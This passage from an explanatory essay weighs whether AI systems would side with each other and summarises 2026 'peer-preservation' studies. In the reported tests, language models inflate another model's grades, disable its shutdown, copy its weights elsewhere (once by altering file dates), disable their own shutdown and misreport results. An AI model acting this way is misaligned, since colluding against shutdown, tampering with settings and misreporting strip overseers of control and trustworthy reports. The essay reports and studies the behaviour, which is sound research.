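There are also good reasons to doubt that AI systems would all side with each other. They need the same kinds of chips and the same electricity, so they may compete more directly with each other than with people. An AI whose goal is to make paperclips has no reason to prefer an AI that makes staples to a human chip engineer merely because the other AI is also a machine. If AI systems can't read or trust each other's code, they have the same trouble relying on promises as people do.

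Copies of one model may still fail to cooperate. In GovSim, a 2024 simulation, groups of agents running on the same language model shared a resource such as a fishery, and with most models they used it up. Those models were much weaker than today's, so the result is mainly of historical interest.

People would not necessarily be safe if AI systems were divided. Neyer suggested that it might be safest to have many different agents instead of giving one unlimited power. Hobson replied that if one superintelligence wanted paperclips and another wanted staples, people might be harmed in the conflict between them.

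Intense competition could also gradually eliminate any concern AI systems have for people. An earlier draft of the same paper, *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020), considers a world in which many AI systems have the same technology and any that falls slightly behind its neighbours dies. Each devotes a share p of its utility function to influencing other agents, for example by caring about treating its allies well, and 1 − p to everything else. A higher p brings in more resources, so each AI has to set p slightly higher than its rivals do, and p approaches 1. The survivors might be very reliable partners for each other, but they would care about almost nothing else. They could agree to limit p, although each might secretly exceed the limit to please a neighbour.

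The story in the published version ends less bleakly. The surviving AI systems adopt a little of each other's goals to build trust, so almost all of them come to give human welfare a small weight. That might be enough to save people if sparing them uses very few resources. But this happens only because one of the AIs cared about people to begin with.

### Do language models protect one another?

In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026), Potter and colleagues tested how AI systems treat each other by giving eight language models the job of assessing another model or managing its files. If they did the job faithfully, the other model would be shut down. Nobody told them to protect it, but they had information about how well it had worked with them in the past.

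All eight models protected the other model at least some of the time. They inflated its marks, turned off the setting that would shut it down, or copied its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to another server. They also protected models they recognised as uncooperative, though less often than cooperative ones.

*AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown of a model it had a good history with in 99.7% of trials. Gemini 3 Pro copied a model's weights in up to 97% of trials. In one case, it was supposed to transfer only recent files, so it changed the weights' date to make them qualify. Claude Haiku 4.5 usually refused the task openly, calling the shutdown unethical and arguing that the other model deserved an appeal. According to *From Safety Risk to Design Principle* (2026), GPT-5.2 misreported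 results and tampered with settings at moderate rates but never copied weights.

The presence of another model also affected how some models protected themselves. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown in 31% of trials when another model was present and in 1% when it was alone. Gemini 3 Flash explained that its shutdown would leave the other model without a partner.

*Peer preservation in LLMs* reports an attempt to repeat the tests with five of the models, using 50 runs for each model, scenario and type of relationship. In most scenarios, the models again gave more protection to more trusted partners. The results for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the original figures, but those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. Potter's team also got different results from those it had published when it reran Gemini 3 Flash with its own unchanged set-up, possibly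 because Google had altered the model in the meantime.

The most informative part of the replication replaced the AI under assessment with a human employee who would lose his job if he got a low score. Across four models, the rates of protecting the employee and protecting the AI did not differ significantly. With samples of this size, a difference of ten or fifteen percentage points could have been missed. Still, the result counts against the idea that these models are loyal to AI systems as a group.

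Details of the set-up had large effects. The smallest model in the Qwen3.5 family looked up its history with the other model only about 46% of the time. Adding one sentence to the task raised this to 99%. Larger Qwen models generally protected the other model less, though the trend was uneven. Giving a model more time to reason increased protection in Gemini 3 Flash but reduced it in GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5.

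Wording also matters for self-protection. Kahn describes Google DeepMind research in which models almost stopped scheming to preserve themselves when the prompt no longer included language stressing the importance of their goal. Dawn Song, who led the work on protecting other models, told him that her team's prompts contained no such language, so the same explanation may not apply. Her team also tried the weight-copying scenarios in two software tools that companies use, and Gemini 3.1 Pro still copied weights often.

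AI agents can coordinate even when a test isn't designed to provoke it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that agents in a July 2026 evaluation coordinated in large numbers although nobody had told them to.

Neyer's argument concerns instrumental reasoning, in which an AI protects a supplier because losing it would harm the AI's own goal. The models in these tests helped other agents without being instructed to, but this doesn't support his argument, because protecting the other model interfered with their assigned goal of grading or moving files correctly. They also gained no repairs, electricity or future help from it.

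In 99% of the cases where Kimi K2.5 misbehaved, its written reasoning acknowledged the conflict with its instructions and gave a justification. But a written justification may not reveal what caused the behaviour. Song told Kahn that her team doesn't know the cause. The possibilities include playing a role, imitating patterns in the training data, applying lessons about avoiding harm too broadly, and a real motive to preserve others. A calculation about who will be useful later would explain why the models protected cooperative partners more, but imitation of human loyalty would explain it equally well.

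An experiment could separate these explanations by varying usefulness and friendliness independently. A model would have a long task of its own and two other agents to assess. One agent would be a past helper with nothing more to offer, and the other would be unpleasant but the only agent able to restart the model's server. If the model protected the unpleasant agent, and stopped when it learned to restart the server itself, that would be evidence of the kind of support Neyer predicted and for Hobson's view of how long such support lasts.
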